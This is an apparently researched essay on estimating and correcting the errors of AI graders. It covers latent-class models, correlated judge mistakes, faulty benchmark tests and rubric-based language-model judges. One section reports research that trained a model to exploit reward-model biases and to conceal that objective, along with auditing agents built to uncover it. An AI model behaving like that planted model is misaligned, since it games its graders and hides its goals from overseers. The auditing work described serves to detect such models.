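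In the experiments, the possible saving was usually well below a factor of two. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, yes-or-no verdicts gave a saving above two only when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts choose between two chatbot answers, the saving with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's stated probability instead of a yes or no increased the saving slightly.

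Those models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on any particular model. Better judges help only if they improve relative to the systems they evaluate, and developers most want to evaluate the newest systems. The main exception is tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that can run a program to test it may make far fewer mistakes than the system that wrote it, in which case the judge can save many more labels.

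Dorner and colleagues assume that people label a random sample of the answers. Dividing the answers into groups and sampling each separately can help somewhat, but in their tests, using the judge still rarely helped more than doubling the number of labels would.

### Reporting a corrected result

Papers often report a judge's raw pass rate without a correction or a confidence interval. Lee and colleagues ask for both, with an interval that accounts for uncertainty from the human labels as well as from the graded cases. In the example with 10,000 answers and 200 labels, an interval based only on the 10,000 verdicts would be 59% to 61%, which excludes the corrected estimate of 56%.

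Fiedler's checklist goes further. It asks authors to report:

- whether the result is corrected, by which method, and what quantity it estimates
- whether it concerns one system or a comparison, since a comparison is easier to get wrong
- how many human labels they used, and whether the systems shared them
- what sources of uncertainty the confidence interval covers
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with their own intervals
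- for comparisons, the difference in J between the systems

The last item on the list is that authors should weaken their claim if J is low or differs between systems, rather than look for the method that gives the most favourable number.

As with kappa, I would add the counts behind all of these. A reader who has each system's two-by-two table can repeat the correction with another method, or see that a specificity of 80% came from four of five answers.

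The direction of a judge's errors matters even when its overall accuracy looks fine. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer et al., 2026) tested eight judges on whether the sources cited in a report were relevant to its claims. The sources were relevant in 79.3% of cases according to human-reviewed labels, but all eight judges passed fewer, from 42.9% to 72.0%. Using one of these judges without correction would understate the share of relevant citations by 7 to 36 percentage points, and averaging the judges wouldn't remove the bias.

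### When nobody has trusted labels

Both corrections require known right answers for at least some cases. If there are none, a developer can still compare several graders and estimate what error rates would explain their pattern of agreement. Statisticians call this a *latent-class model* because each case belongs to a class, such as acceptable or unacceptable, that nobody observes.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979, for clinicians who record different answers about the same patient. Its central assumption is that the graders' mistakes are independent once the true class is known. For example, if an answer is unacceptable, one grader's failure to notice must not make another grader more likely to miss it.

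Whether the error rates can be worked out at all depends partly on counting. Each yes-or-no grader has an unknown sensitivity and an unknown specificity, and the share of positive cases is also unknown. With k graders there are 2^k possible patterns of verdicts. Their frequencies have to add up to 100%, so the data supply 2^k − 1 independent figures:

| Design | Unknowns | Figures from the data |
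|---|---|---|
| One grader | 3 | 1 |
| Two graders | 5 | 3 |
| Three graders | 7 | 7 |
| Four graders | 9 | 15 |
| Two graders, two populations | 6 | 6 |

Two graders are too few, because many different combinations of error rates would produce the same data. Three are just enough.

The last row is the design that Siu Hui and Stephen Walter proposed in 1980 for diagnostic tests. They applied two tests to two populations. Each population supplies three figures, which gives six figures for six unknowns (each test's sensitivity and specificity, and each population's prevalence). The populations must differ in prevalence, because otherwise the second adds no new information, and the tests must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. A developer could use answers from a weak system and a strong one as the two populations, but judges' error rates can change from one system to another,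 as they did in Fiedler's biology results.

Even with enough figures, the model fits exactly as well if we swap the names of the two classes, so that every sensitivity of 0.9 becomes a false-positive rate of 0.9. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) resolves this ambiguity by choosing the version that agrees better with the majority vote, which works if the graders are mostly better than chance.

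### Estimating the error rates step by step

Suppose three graders assess 1,000 answers, half of which are acceptable. Grader A is right on 90% of both acceptable and unacceptable answers, and graders B and C are each right on 70%. Their mistakes are unrelated. On average, all three will agree on 450 answers, A will disagree with the other two on 130, B will be the odd one out on 210, and C on another 210. The developer sees only these verdicts, and Dawid and Skene's method works back to the error rates:

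1. Start with the majority vote as a provisional answer for each case.
2. Compare each grader with the provisional answers to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. A matches the majority on 87% of cases, and B and C on 79% each.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is acceptable. If A passes an answer and B and C fail it, the probability is now 32%, where the majority vote had simply called it unacceptable.
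4. Estimate the error rates again, counting that answer as 32% acceptable and 68% unacceptable. A's accuracy is now 85%, and B's and C's is 74%.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the figures stop changing.

With these counts, the figures settle at the correct values of 90%, 70% and 70%. An answer that only A passes now has a 62% chance of being acceptable, because A is accurate enough to outweigh the other two graders. The procedure is an example of the *expectation–maximisation* (EM) algorithm, and it works the same way with more graders and more than two classes. It can settle on a poor solution, so running it from several starting points is sensible.

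In this simple example, we can get the same result by hand. If two graders have accuracies a and b and unrelated mistakes, then

2 × (their agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Grader A agrees with B on 66% of cases and with C on 66%, and B agrees with C on 58%. The left-hand side is therefore 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so A's accuracy is 90%. Two graders aren't enough because one agreement rate can't determine two accuracies.

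### When graders share mistakes

In that calculation, B and C look mediocre because they agree with each other on only 58% of cases. If they made the same mistakes, they would agree more often and the method would take this as evidence that they were accurate. The table keeps the true accuracies at 90% for A and 70% for B and C, and keeps A's mistakes unrelated to theirs:

| How B and C make mistakes | B and C agree | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C |
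|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 58% | 90% | 70% |
| Together on 20% of cases | 80% | 71% | 89% |
| Always together | 100% | 66% | 100% |

In the last row, the method rates B and C as perfect and A, the best grader, as the worst. Its estimate of the system's quality can also be wrong. If only 20% of the answers were really acceptable, B and C would each pass 38% of all the answers, and the method would estimate that 38% were acceptable.

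We couldn't detect the problem from the fit, because with three graders there are as many unknowns as figures, and the model reproduces the observed verdicts exactly in all three rows. A fourth grader would leave six extra figures for checking the assumption. But if we allow every pair of graders to have related mistakes, with a different strength for acceptable and unacceptable answers, four graders give 21 unknowns and only 15 figures. Five graders give 31 of each, and that model still leaves out mistakes that three or more graders share for a common reason.

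*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models this kind of dependence. That is an improvement if the form of dependence it assumes is roughly right, but the judges' votes alone may not show whether it is. The same problem led the FDA to ask for results under several error models. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption, on the grounds that language models share training data, benchmarks and methods. Without that assumption, the votes can only narrow the answer to a range.

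A small trusted sample is a much better remedy. If people labelled 50 random answers, they would find grader B wrong on about 15. That would put its accuracy between roughly 56% and 81%, which rules out both 89% and 100%. A developer who can't get 50 labels has little basis for claims about the system.

### How far language models' errors overlap

Recent studies suggest that language models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their mistakes had been unrelated, there would have been fewer than one such item. All nine were right on 290 items, so when the judges were unanimous, they could have been wrong up to 15% of the time.

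The paper expresses this as an *effective number* of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

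*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap in judges' errors on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. The correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 across 68 smaller panels. Neither mixing models from different companies nor varying the instructions removed the shared errors. However, errors overlapped more among models from the same family on one dataset, so a mixed panel is probably still better than several versions of one model.

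The effective number is an average, so it doesn't apply to every verdict. Judges may make unrelated errors on ordinary answers but all fall for the same trick on a few others. A unanimous vote would then be very reliable on the ordinary answers and worthless on those few.

Using a different type of model doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with "decision models", a cheaper and faster alternative. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels and tended to make the same mistakes. The paper considers several causes, including a tendency to avoid top marks, overly literal reading of the instructions, and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, but it can't distinguish between them. If unwritten conventions are the main cause, some of the judges' "mistakes" are reasonable readings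 of incomplete instructions, and better instructions would help more than additional judges.

The citation study by Leung and colleagues is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it may seem. To produce the labels, six judges from three companies assessed 624 citations for relevance and factual support. The average kappa between pairs of judges was 0.62 for relevance and 0.67 for support. The judges were unanimous on 870 of the 1,248 decisions, and a person settled the other 378. On these disputed cases, individual judges matched the person's label 38% to 85% of the time for relevance and 43% to 67% for support.

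Judges that mostly agree can therefore still be poor guides to difficult cases. But Leung and colleagues selected these cases because the judges disagreed, so at least one judge had to be wrong on each, and we would expect a low match rate even if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. Shared mistakes would be among the 870 unanimous decisions. The reviewer confirmed these, but by checking the judges' decisions instead of labelling the citations from scratch, and people who see a plausible verdict first may be inclined to accept it. A better test would be to have someone who hadn't seen the verdicts label a random sample of the unanimous cases.

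### Rewarding graders for matching their peers

*Peer prediction* is another way to use agreement without knowing the right answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 to reward people for honest opinions that nobody can verify. A rater earns more when their report helps predict what another rater will report. Under the right conditions, a rater who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too.

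Rewarding raters just for agreeing would encourage them all to give the most common answer, so later versions subtract the agreement expected by chance. One way is to score two raters by how often their verdicts match on the same case, minus how often one rater's verdict on a case matches the other's verdict on a different case. If half the answers are acceptable, and the raters each judge 90% of all answers correctly and make mistakes independently, their verdicts match 82% of the time on the same case and 50% of the time on different cases, for a score of 0.32. Two raters who pass every answer match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score 0.

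But suppose that two raters ignore quality and pass only the answers longer than 200 words, which make up half the set. They always agree when they rate the same answer and agree 50% of the time when they rate different ones, so they score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 and beat the honest raters. A high score shows that raters are responding to something in the answers, which may not be quality. Human raters who can't communicate may settle on honest reading as the most obvious way to agree. Language-model judges with similar training may use the same shortcut without coordinating, so for them a high peer-prediction score is weak evidence of accuracy.

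## Finding something to measure in AI outputs

If judges that resemble one another tend to make the same mistakes, a developer needs some answers that come from elsewhere. For retinal photographs they came from a scanner. An AI system's answer has no nerve fibre layer to measure, so developers use four kinds of substitute:

| Reference | Label | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program tests and proof checkers** | Pass or fail | Writing the tests or the formal statement, after which each check is cheap | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
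| **Planted facts or behaviours** | The answer the experimenter planted | Building each case, which can mean training a whole model | Problems nobody thought to plant |
| **Later outcomes** | What happened | Waiting, often for months | What would have happened after a different decision |
| **Laboratory measurement** | An instrument's reading | Materials, equipment and staff time for every case | Whether the property matters in use |

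### Tests and maintainers

Developers have relied on tests most heavily in software. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before the problem was fixed, and writes a *patch*, a proposed change to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some check that the patch solves the problem, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

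A project's maintainers, who decide which patches to merge into the code, expect more of a patch than passing tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has compared the two standards twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed all of the original programmers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had problems such as bad formatting, and one didn't do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that making one of these four usable would take a person 26 minutes on average.

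Four patches is a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is much stronger. Four maintainers, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them where any patch came from, and asked them not to penalise patches for lacking their own tests. For the main comparison, the maintainers reviewed only AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted those that had failed as rejected.

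On average, the models scored 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points. These two gaps imply averages of about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, about 42% of the patches that passed the tests would be unacceptable, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

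Dividing by 0.68 is the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the maintainers as the imperfect test. It assumes that they accept 68% of good patches (their sensitivity) and no bad ones (a specificity of 100%). If they accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good, not 50%, and the true gap would be wider than METR estimated. The 68% comes from 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

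The maintainers rejected patches for not solving the problem, breaking other code, or having poor code quality, which meant being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches from it that passed the tests and didn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

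The gap was 18 points for the project scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a strict or lenient maintainer could explain much of that difference. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study is about a year old, and the gap may differ for current models.

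This comparison is between an instrument and experts, as in the study of macular swelling, but here the experts are usually the better reference. The retinal specialists were trying to infer something that the scanner measured directly. With code, the question is usually whether a project can use the patch. Maintainers decide that, and tests cover only part of what they look for. For a script that someone will run once and throw away, the tests might be the better reference, because nobody will have to maintain it.

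Tests are still valuable because they give the same result every time and are easy to rerun. Maintainers, by contrast, disagreed with the projects' own earlier decisions on about a third of the human patches. A developer could run the tests on every patch, have maintainers review a random sample, and use their reviews to correct the overall score.

### When the tests are wrong

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 problems, and they found an acceptable patch for only one problem. METR didn't choose these patches at random, and even with a random sample of this size, the true share of such problems could be as high as 19%. Work at OpenAI suggests that tests reject good patches fairly often.

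OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose these 138 because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

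In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the agent must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a patch that fixed three. This is another form of information mismatch, because the label depends on requirements that the agent can't see.

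The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. This is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated earlier. Looking at problems that a model fails helps to find tests that reject correct work, but it is likely to miss tests that accept faulty work, because the model usually passes those.

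Faulty problems also make up a larger share of failures as models improve, so a fault rate that hardly mattered when a benchmark was new can account for most failures a few years later. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 problems reject every correct answer. A model that solves half of the other 90 fails 55 problems, and the faulty ones are 18% of those failures. A model that solves 95% of the 90 fails about 14.5, and the faulty ones are 69%.

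OpenAI also found that all the models it examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't. It had apparently memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. On a faulty problem like this, a model that has memorized the original fix will score higher than one that writes an equally good fix of its own.

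OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew this advice in July 2026 when it published an audit of the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents then investigated each flagged problem and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem, forming their own opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken (34.1%).

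Neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter hadn't flagged. If one in ten of those were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise to 40%. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the problems are broken could be too low, just as studies undercount cancers when they follow up only positive screens.

Models can also pass broken problems. The best score on the public set was 80.3%, but the agents found only 73% of the problems sound and the engineers only 66%. The top model must therefore have passed broken problems that make up at least 8% of the benchmark by the agents' count, or 14% by the engineers'. Some of these problems had tests that checked too little. The engineers listed this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement.

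### Answers and proofs in mathematics

Labels from mathematics can still be wrong, though they seem safer because an answer's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, experts write difficult problems with definite answers, and a model submits a short program that returns its answer. The experts can get the stored answer wrong or leave the question ambiguous.

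Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems had errors. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% and used 10% as a cautious estimate. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. On 12 June, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set.

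According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), correcting the benchmark raised all the models' scores but changed their rankings little. The errors had therefore distorted claims about what models could do more than comparisons between them. In October 2025, Epoch had guessed that then-current models would never solve more than 70% of the problems, even with unlimited attempts. It attributed 10 points of the remaining 30 to errors and concluded that 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach. Since 42% of the problems turned out to have errors, errors could have accounted for much more than 10 of those 30 points. On the corrected set, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest.

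A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. To check the reasoning, mathematicians can use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer checks line by line. The checker is very reliable, but it only confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written. If the statement leaves out the condition that a number must be positive, the model may have proved something easier than the intended theorem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 problems. AI wrote 18 of the formal statements, and Epoch acknowledges that these may contain errors. People still have to check the statement, though this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

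Many proofs never reach that stage. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The commentator Zvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a group without Lean proofs.

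Proof checkers also can't judge whether a result is interesting or whether anyone can follow it. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and considered only seven relevant. Another mathematician described a colleague who couldn't understand a manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Benchmarks that depend on automatic checking can leave out whole kinds of mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says its collection of unsolved problems includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify, which excludes a problem whose best solution would be a new theory.

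### Planting the answer

Planting errors in a text gives an experimenter known errors to test a grader on. If someone plants 50 bugs in a program and a grader finds 40, the grader's sensitivity to bugs of that kind is about 80%. Its specificity is harder to establish. If the grader also flags 20 other places, some of these may be real bugs that nobody planted, so a person has to check them before counting them as false alarms.

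Researchers can also plant behaviours in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue high scores from *reward models*, the learned graders that developers use in training. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited some biases left out of this second stage, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

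Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. This is useful evidence that an audit can work, but because only one team was limited to messages, it is little evidence of how much each kind of access helps.

Later researchers automated the search. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that an AI investigator identified the same model's hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and that combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*. Their investigator did better on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it than on models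 that had learned it from examples.

Because of that difference, success on planted behaviours may not carry over to unplanned ones, since how a model acquires a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. Planted objectives usually come from a concentrated set of training material. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training changes a model's internal activity in ways that reveal the subject of the training material, even when the model is reading unrelated text. Mixing in ordinary text during training removed most of the trace. A behaviour that emerged gradually from ordinary training might leave no such trace, and no document in the training data would describe it.

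Planted behaviours are also easy to state, because whoever planted them had to state them first. An unplanned behaviour could be a loose tendency that appears only in certain situations, and two investigators might reasonably describe it differently. Planted behaviours still require some judgement, though. Kutsyk and Zieliński knew exactly what each of their models had learned, but they needed a judge to decide whether a written description matched it.

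The investigators in these experiments also usually know there is something to find. Suppose an audit method detects 90% of hidden objectives and raises a false alarm on 10% of normal models. An experiment in which every model has a hidden objective would never reveal the false alarms, but if only 2% of real models have one, about 85% of the method's alarms would be false. Researchers who test an audit method on models with planted objectives should therefore include some untouched models, without telling the investigators which is which.

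### Waiting for the outcome

Some AI outputs can be checked against later events. ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests language models on questions about events that haven't happened yet. The models can't have seen the answers in training, and nobody has to rate the forecasts because they are scored against what happens.

A label can record accurately what happened and still contain very little information about how good the forecast was. Forecasts are commonly scored with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, always forecasting 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and always forecasting 80% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22.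 But on any one question, the 80% forecast scores either 0.05 better or 0.15 worse than the 70% forecast. The expected difference of 0.01 would need roughly 320 independent questions to reach even the usual threshold of statistical significance.

Outcomes also depend on what people do after the grader scores an output. If a grader warns that a patch will crash a website and the team fixes the patch before deploying it, the site doesn't crash and the correct warning looks like a false alarm. If the team rejects the patch, there is no outcome to measure. Outcomes therefore work best as labels when nobody acts on the grader's scores for a while, or when people choose at random which cases to act on.

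### Measuring in a laboratory

When an AI system proposes a drug molecule or a recipe for a material, a laboratory can make the substance and measure the result. This is the closest equivalent to the eye scan, and it has the same weakness when a person or program has to interpret the instrument's output.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) originally reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Models trained on the scientific literature suggested recipes, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024) re-examined the products and concluded that the laboratory hadn't discovered any new materials. It found that the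 automated X-ray analysis was unreliable and that the predictions had assumed each element occupies its own position in the crystal. Elements can share positions, and the result is often a material that chemists already know.

The X-ray patterns were objective, but the labels "made" and "new" depended on how someone interpreted the patterns. If chemists had examined a random sample of the patterns, they would probably have found the problem early, at a small fraction of the cost of the laboratory.

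### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

None of these references can show whether a piece of strategic advice is wise or an essay is insightful. A developer might still hope to train a grader on tasks with checkable answers and then use it on tasks without them. This is difficult to test, because measuring success on an uncheckable task requires the missing labels. Researchers instead train a grader on one kind of checkable task and test it on another, which stands in for the uncheckable kind.

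*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison for *process reward models*, learned graders that score each step of a model's reasoning. Most of these had been trained on mathematics. To test whether a grader helps in another subject, researchers have a language model answer each question many times, then compare a simple majority vote with one that gives more weight to the solutions the grader scores higher. On multiple-choice law questions, a leading grader trained on mathematics improved on the simple vote by 1.3%, while the paper's own grader, trained on reasoning from many subjects including law, improved on it by 7.9%.

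The mathematical grader's skill therefore carried over to law only slightly. The two graders had different training methods and data, so the subject may not explain the whole difference. But multiple-choice law is much closer to mathematics than most uncheckable work, so transfer to an essay or a business plan could easily be worse.

Earlier experiments in *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) suggest the same. They tested how reward models behaved under 69 changes between the training and test material. The reward models didn't reliably learn to judge whether an answer followed its instructions, and tended to prefer answers that resembled ordinary internet text. Newer models may generalise better, but the problem could persist, because when two qualities go together in the training data, a grader can match the labels by learning either one.

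METR's 2025 review hints at how this could happen with code. Documentation was inadequate in 75% of the patches that passed the tests and 89% of those that failed, and formatting problems were about equally common in both groups (75% and 73%). Only four patches passed, so this is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, a grader that learned to predict test results would learn little about documentation or formatting.

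Patches like those in METR's 2026 study would allow a more direct experiment. A developer could train a grader on test results alone, then give it new patches that all passed their tests and see whether its scores predict which ones maintainers accept. If they do, the grader has learned something about good code that the tests didn't measure.

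## Language-model judges of open-ended work

No test suite can determine whether a legal essay is well argued or a reply to a distressed person is safe. Experts can grade such work, but slowly. When OpenAI had experts grade attempts to reproduce AI research papers, each paper took tens of hours. Developers therefore often use a language-model judge, and how they set it up affects what it can grade and how they should check it.

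### How developers build a judge

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a written prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used judges on medical tasks, and 132 of them relied on prompt design. Only ten trained the judge further, and six gave it retrieved documents such as clinical guidelines or patient records.

The judge's prompt contains the task, the output to grade and the rating instructions. It can also include a *rubric* (a list of criteria), a reference answer and a few graded examples. In one reviewed study, a judge decided whether an AI system's advice to a doctor matched a specialist's, and its prompt included one example of a match and one of a mismatch. Developers often ask the judge to explain its verdict. Explanations help people find faults in the instructions, but a wrong verdict can come with a convincing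 explanation.

The judge can score one output at a time or choose the better of two. With single scores, a developer can set a minimum standard, but the scores are of little use if the judge gives nearly everything 4 out of 5. Comparisons avoid that problem, but they only show which output is better, and both may be unusable. Comparing every pair also takes many more judgments, since ten systems make 45 pairs for every question. Judges may favour whichever answer comes first, so developers commonly run each pair in both orders and can record a tie if the choice changes.

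Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a judge can give the same answer different scores on different runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that judges' scores were unreliable from run to run and "almost arbitrary in the worst case". Developers can reduce this variation by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, which makes it pick the most probable next word each time. They can also average several runs. If a judge's scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of four runs has a standard deviation of 0.5.

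Taking a majority vote over repeated runs doesn't help when a judge is usually wrong about an answer. If the judge passes a flawed answer in 60% of runs, the majority of five runs will pass it 68% of the time, so voting makes the mistake more likely. At a temperature of zero, the judge would probably give the same wrong verdict every time.

### Moving judgement into a rubric

A judge prompted only to decide whether an answer is good has to determine what a good answer contains and how much each part matters. With a detailed rubric, experts make those decisions in advance, and the judge checks whether the answer includes each part.

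*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses detailed rubrics to grade AI agents on writing code that reproduces a machine-learning paper's results without using the authors' code. The team wrote a rubric for each of 20 papers with one of that paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. Each rubric divides a broad goal into smaller ones until an expert who knows the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, or about 416 per paper.

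The rubric also gives each part a weight. Suppose the main experiment has a weight of 3 and a side experiment has a weight of 1. An agent meets three of the four equally weighted requirements for the main experiment and none for the side experiment. Its score is (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 56%. If the two experiments had equal weights, the same verdicts would give 38%. That difference comes from the weights, which experts set, so replacing the judge wouldn't change it.

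Some requirements in PaperBench concern the code itself, and others concern whether it ran and whether its results match the original paper's. PaperBench runs each agent's code on a fresh machine before grading, so the judge can see real outputs. A cheaper version of the benchmark skips this step and grades only the code. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so grading the code alone seems to be a weak substitute for running it and grading the results too.

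If the experts who write a rubric forget a requirement, the judge won't penalise an agent for missing it. A rubric written for one paper also can't be reused for another. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of answers about health, likewise uses a separate rubric for each prompt (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*). Applying the same general criteria to every response can save experts' time, but it leaves more for the judge to interpret.

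### Two judges compared with experts

Starace and colleagues had experts grade some submissions, then tested several models as judges by comparing the models' grades with the experts'. Random guessing had an F1 score of 0.49, GPT-4o 0.73 and o3-mini 0.83. They chose o3-mini, which cost about $66 per submission, and called it "a reasonable stand-in for a human judge".

The comparison treats the experts' labels as correct, so the F1 score doesn't measure how often a second expert would agree with them. It also doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes raise or lower a submission's total. Like uncorrected pass rates, these totals tend to be too high when the true score is low, and the best agent on PaperBench averaged only 21.0%. If a judge were right on 85% of the requirements a submission meets and 85% of those it doesn't, a submission that deserves 20% would get 29%. PaperBench's judge may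 not have this problem, but a developer would need to know its error rates on both kinds of requirements to rule it out.

A detailed checklist is harder to write for a slide deck or a design file. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks with outputs like these from professionals in 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For the 220 tasks OpenAI published, other experts from the same occupation ranked pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour.

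OpenAI also trained a grader to make these comparisons. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The paper describes the difference as only 5%, but neither figure is high, since a coin flip would reach 50% if every comparison had a winner. If one piece of work were always truly better and everyone's mistakes were unrelated, these rates would imply that each expert was right 82% of the time and the grader 75%.

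A majority of three such experts would be right 92% of the time. OpenAI had three experts grade each piece of AI work in its main results, so a developer who replaced that panel with the automated grader could lose much more accuracy than the 5-point gap suggests. These accuracy figures are rough because the experts also considered style and layout, and there may be no right answer to which of two layouts is better.

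Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend comparison by human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute. They also don't provide automated grades for all 220 tasks. Their position is sensible for a grader at this level, but the grader could still help a developer compare early versions of a system before paying for experts.

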